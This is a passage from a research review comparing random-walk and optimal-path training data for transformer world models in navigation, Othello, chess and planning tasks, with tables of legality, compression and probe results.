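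Whether this counts as a failure of the world model depends partly on the definition. Under the 2024 definition, a model that loses its place has lost the state, even if its map is good. An illegal turn is equally useless to someone relying on the directions, whether the model has a bad map or has lost its place. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, because a model with a good map might need only practice on long trips. Beckmann and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

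Their detailed analysis of errors also covers only the random-walk model, so it gives no reason to think that the shortest-path models have an equally good map and only lose track of their location on it.

### Changing the objective instead of the routes

Teoh and colleagues kept the random-walk data and changed how the model learns from it. In their method, NextLat, a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the transformer to keep all the information required for later predictions in its current state, so it relies less on looking back over the whole route.

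The paper compares NextLat with ordinary next-token training and with two methods that predict several future tokens. Multi-token prediction predicts each future token separately, while joint multi-token prediction takes the earlier ones into account when predicting the later ones.

| Training method | Next-token test | Valid routes | Compression precision | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
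|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |
| True map | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | – | 100% |

"Effective dimensions" estimates how many dimensions a model's internal states occupy, and a lower number means a more compact representation. With the same data, compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 depending on the training objective, a range about as wide as the gap between the shortest-path and random-walk models in 2024. The joint multi-token model has by far the lowest compression score but handles detours slightly better than the ordinary model, so a higher compression score doesn't always come with better handling of detours.

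NextLat's lead shrank when Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models with the original code:

| Model | Compression: Teoh and colleagues | Compression: re-measured | Random detours: Teoh and colleagues | Adversarial detours: re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.65 | 0.523 | 85% | 77.5% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 0.556 | 95% | 78.5% |

Teoh and colleagues limited their trips to destinations at most 50 moves away, while the original test allows up to 100. Compression falls steeply with distance, so this difference probably explains much of the drop. The detour results also differ because adversarial detours are harder than random ones.

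NextLat's advantage is clearer inside the models. The street probe scored 94.8% on NextLat and 81.9% on the ordinary model of the same size. On long trips, the wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 0.24% of steps in NextLat, 0.56% in the ordinary model and 1.52% in the original random-walk model. Intersections are almost as easy to identify in the original model as in the two newer ones, so most of its extra errors seem to come from less reliable tracking. But both newer models processed about six times as many tokens as the original, so longer training may explain part of their improvement.

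Teoh and colleagues trained only on random walks, so their results do not show whether a better objective could make up for the narrow range of routes in shortest-path data.

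## Does random training data also win in games and planning?

Researchers have made similar comparisons beyond Manhattan, using board games, planning problems and small grids. Models trained on random data did better in some and worse in others, depending largely on how much data each model had and what counted as success.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two networks of the same design that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on games of random legal moves. The last two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues' own measurements.

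| Measurement | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares that the best probe got wrong | 9.4% | 1.7% |

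An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so replacing 1% of moves puts at least one detour in about 45% of games. The championship model failed in 34% of games, so a single unexpected move was usually enough to make it produce an illegal move later, as with the shortest-path taxi model.

The compression and distinction tests favor the random-game model. Vafa and colleagues drew the test boards from 1,000 simulated random games, and championship players would never reach many of those boards. Both tests also penalize the championship model for rejecting bad but legal moves, just as they penalize the shortest-path taxi models. The detour test does not penalize models for this.

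A larger problem is that Li and colleagues trained the championship model on about 112,000 games and the random-game model on 20 million, nearly 180 times as many.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained models on smaller samples of the same two collections. They then counted how often each model's top prediction was illegal in new games of the kind it had trained on. These are the results for GPT-2, trained from scratch:

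| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Full championship set (over 110,000) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| Full random set (over 20 million) | – | under 0.1% |

When both were trained on 20,000 games, the championship model made fewer illegal predictions than the random-game model. The same was true of all six other network designs that Yuan and Søgaard trained from scratch. The full championship set also gave better results than 2 million random games. The random-game model therefore has a large lead in legal moves only when it is trained on far more data.

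This doesn't mean that a model learns the rules better from championship games. Strong players tend to repeat the same openings and patterns, so the championship model's test was probably easier. Yuan and Søgaard also did not run the compression, distinction or detour tests, and the random-game model might still do better on those if both models were trained on the same amount of data.

### Chess

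In chess, a model trained on human games made fewer errors than one trained on a similar amount of random play. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, ask only whether a model is sound, meaning that the move it chooses is always legal. A sound model may still reject many legal moves, whereas the 2024 definition of a recovered world model requires a model to accept them all. Balogh and Jelasity chose the weaker requirement partly because a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold implies that no method is guaranteed to learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone, even when a finite automaton describes that set.

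They trained transformers with 86 million parameters for three epochs on each set of games. Each model then played black in 1,000 games that started from ten-move openings in its own training data. White played random legal moves. The model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end of the game.

| Training games | Training tokens | All failures | Illegal moves | Wrong endings | Average moves per game |
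|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 98 million | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 |
| 500,000 human | 76 million | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 |
| 10 million random | 1.96 billion | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 |
| 16 million human | 2.31 billion | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 |

The large human set has only 18% more tokens than the large random set, a smaller difference than in the number of games, because random games are longer. Data size can therefore hardly explain a gap of 67% to 11%. When each model was trained on 500,000 games, the human-game model also failed less often, although its training set had fewer tokens. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with the network design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and found gaps in the same direction.

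However, the overall failure rate overstates the difference in how well the models learned the rules. The large random-game model's games lasted twice as long, which gave it more chances to fail. The human-game model probably finished sooner because it had learned to win, and a random opponent is easy to checkmate.

Dividing the illegal-move failures by average game length gives about 0.9 failures per 1,000 moves for the large random-game model and 1.0 for the large human-game model. For the smaller pair, the rates are 7.7 for the random-game model and 11.1 for the human-game model. These rates are rough, but they suggest that the human-game models have no real advantage in avoiding illegal moves.

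The two types of failure also don't account for all the failures. For the large random-game model, they cover 25.7% of games, while the overall failure rate is 67.3%. The paper does not explain the rest. Many may come from games that ran past 150 moves, the limit in the training data, because Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly become unreliable beyond that point. If so, these failures reflect a problem with long sequences more than a poor grasp of chess.

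Balogh and Jelasity themselves argue that the human-game model only appears sound. In their view, it plays sensible moves that keep the game close to positions it knows. To test this, they started its games from random openings instead of human ones:

| Opening | Failures against random moves |
|---|---|
| From its training data | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% |

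The human-game model is clearly less reliable in unfamiliar positions, but even after 60 random moves it failed less often than the random-game model did after openings from its own training data (67.3%). The ranking was the same under the strongest attack, in which white picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. This attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against the random-game model, compared with about 39% against the human-game model after familiar openings and 86.4% after 60 random moves.

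A fair comparison would start both models from the same positions. The random-game model started after only ten moves, so it had more of the game left in which to fail. Balogh and Jelasity also do not separate illegal moves from wrong endings in the tests with random openings.

The ranking reverses when white plays the legal moves to which the model assigns the highest probability. The human-game model then failed in 28.7% of games and the random-game model in 17.2%. Most of the human-game model's failures were wrong endings. It may have learned these from games in which players resigned, since about 70% of its training games stop before the rules require it.

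### More states or more legal moves?

Random data could help by showing a model more of the world's states or more of the legal moves in each state. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) partly separate these explanations with an experiment in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, to write plans in two simple domains. In Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a stack. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between cities.

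Every training example gives a goal, a starting state and a list of actions. The researchers made three sets of examples:

- Optimal plans came from a standard planning program.
- Random walks took two to five random valid actions, and the state where they stopped became the goal.
- Cycle-free walks also took random actions, but never returned to a state they had already visited.

The sets had the same number of plans, about 22,000 each for Blocksworld and 16,000 each for Logistics, but not necessarily the same number of actions. Almost all the plans the trained models wrote for new problems of the same size were valid.

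The researchers then stopped each plan at a random point and listed every possible next action. A model passed if it gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Domain | Random walks | Cycle-free walks | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |

Yet probes could distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in all the models, so the models trained on optimal plans contain information that their output probabilities do not reflect. This supports the point that a model can represent every valid action even if it outputs only the best one.

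However, Emami and colleagues did not show that the models use this information when they plan. Even in the random-walk models, probes were poor at reading some facts about the state, such as which block is on top of which.

Ordinary random walks often undo their own moves, so Emami and colleagues removed the cycles to make the walks explore further. Scores on this test fell by more than half. They should have risen if coverage were what mattered here, so the result is a problem for the idea that random data helps by covering more states.

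Emami and colleagues suggest that this happened because removing cycles also rules out some valid actions. In both domains, the last action can always be undone, for example by putting down a block that the arm has just picked up. A cycle-free walk never does this, so a model trained on such walks can learn to give a legal action almost no probability, and one such action is enough to fail the test.

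A rough calculation fits this explanation. At the start of a plan there is nothing to undo, so the problem should not arise there. If plans of two, three, four and five actions are equally common, a randomly chosen point is the first action about 32% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 0.32$$

That is close to the scores of 36% and 33%. It could be a coincidence, and scores for each step of the plan would show whether it is.

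An earlier result from Othello also suggests that a model does not need full coverage. Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million random games that left out one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. But Othello has the same rules everywhere on the board, so a model can learn them from the remaining games. Learning the streets in one neighborhood does not show which streets are one-way in another, so coverage probably matters more for the taxi models.

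Balogh and Jelasity exposed models to more legal moves without changing the training games. In their alternative to next-token training, the model learns to spread its probability evenly over the pieces that can move, and then over the squares that the chosen piece can reach. With this method, the moves that the human-game models accepted matched the true set of legal moves more closely. Under ordinary next-token training, the random-game models also matched the legal moves better than the human-game models did.

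The alternative did not make the models' chosen moves more reliable. For the model trained on 16 million human games, illegal-move failures against random play rose from 4.9% to 15.1%, but its games also lasted 2.6 times as long, so the failure rate per move hardly changed. Learning about every legal move seems to help a model accept the right set of moves, which improves its score on the distinction test, without making its top choice legal more often.

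### Planning with more blocks

The random-walk models' advantage in planning also disappeared on larger problems. Emami and colleagues trained the Blocksworld models on problems with three to five blocks, then tested them on problems with six to ten. The table shows how often the models reached the goal and, in brackets, how often all their actions were valid.

| Blocks | Random walks | Cycle-free walks | Optimal plans |
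|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% (72%) | 53% (53%) | 59% (64%) |
| 7 | 0% (60%) | 28% (30%) | 31% (40%) |
| 8 | 0% (55%) | 6% (14%) | 14% (23%) |
| 10 | 0% (58%) | 0% (4%) | 6% (10%) |

The random-walk model wrote the most valid plans but never reached a goal. A likely reason is that its training goals were never more than five actions away, and often closer because the walks doubled back, so it had little practice with long plans. If its plans were short, it also had fewer chances to make an illegal move. The random-walk taxi model has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues traced many of its errors to trips longer than it usually saw in training.

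The cycle-free and optimal-plan models did about equally well with six blocks, given how widely the optimal-plan result varied between training runs. Removing cycles hurt the ranking of valid actions but greatly improved planning on larger problems. This improvement may have come from walks that explored further, goals that took more actions to reach, or both.

### A new map in every prompt

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, compared random walks with shortest paths on a 4×4 grid. Unlike the taxi models, theirs could not memorize a map, because the researchers renamed the 16 locations in every sequence. The model had to work out the layout from a walk in the prompt that named each location and the direction of each move. The experiment therefore tested whether a model learns a method for building maps.

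One model learned to predict every step of 120-step random walks. A second was given a walk that visited each location exactly once and learned to produce the shortest path between two locations. The third was the second model trained further on shortest-path problems, with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt instead.

The random-walk model developed something like a coordinate system. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear probe could read a location's coordinates with high accuracy. When the researchers erased the activations for all past directions in the early layers, the model almost always failed to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves, but it succeeded every time when they erased them from the eighth layer on. By that point, it no longer needed the past directions to track its location. On a larger 5×5 grid, 98.3% of its next-step predictions were correct.

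The shortest-path model was perfect on the task it was trained for but scored 0% when the walk in the prompt had a different length. It also represented locations in the top and bottom halves of the grid as near mirror images, a shortcut that suited its training walks. The third model handled random walks of 10 to 50 steps with over 97% accuracy and found 42.2% of shortest paths on 5×5 grids. Both models still depended on past directions in every layer.

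The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because predicting one legal step is easier than producing a whole shortest path. The amount of training also differed, although all the models used the same 124-million-parameter design and a million examples per training set. The random-walk model learned from every step of its walks, about 240 million steps over two epochs. The second model learned only from the shortest paths, which averaged four locations each, or about 48 million locations over 12 epochs.

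The third model's prompts contained random walks, but it was never trained to predict their next steps, and it did not develop the random-walk model's self-sufficient map. This suggests that a model has to predict random moves, not just receive them as input, to build such a map. However, the third model started from the shortest-path model and may have kept its old method. Training a model from scratch on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.
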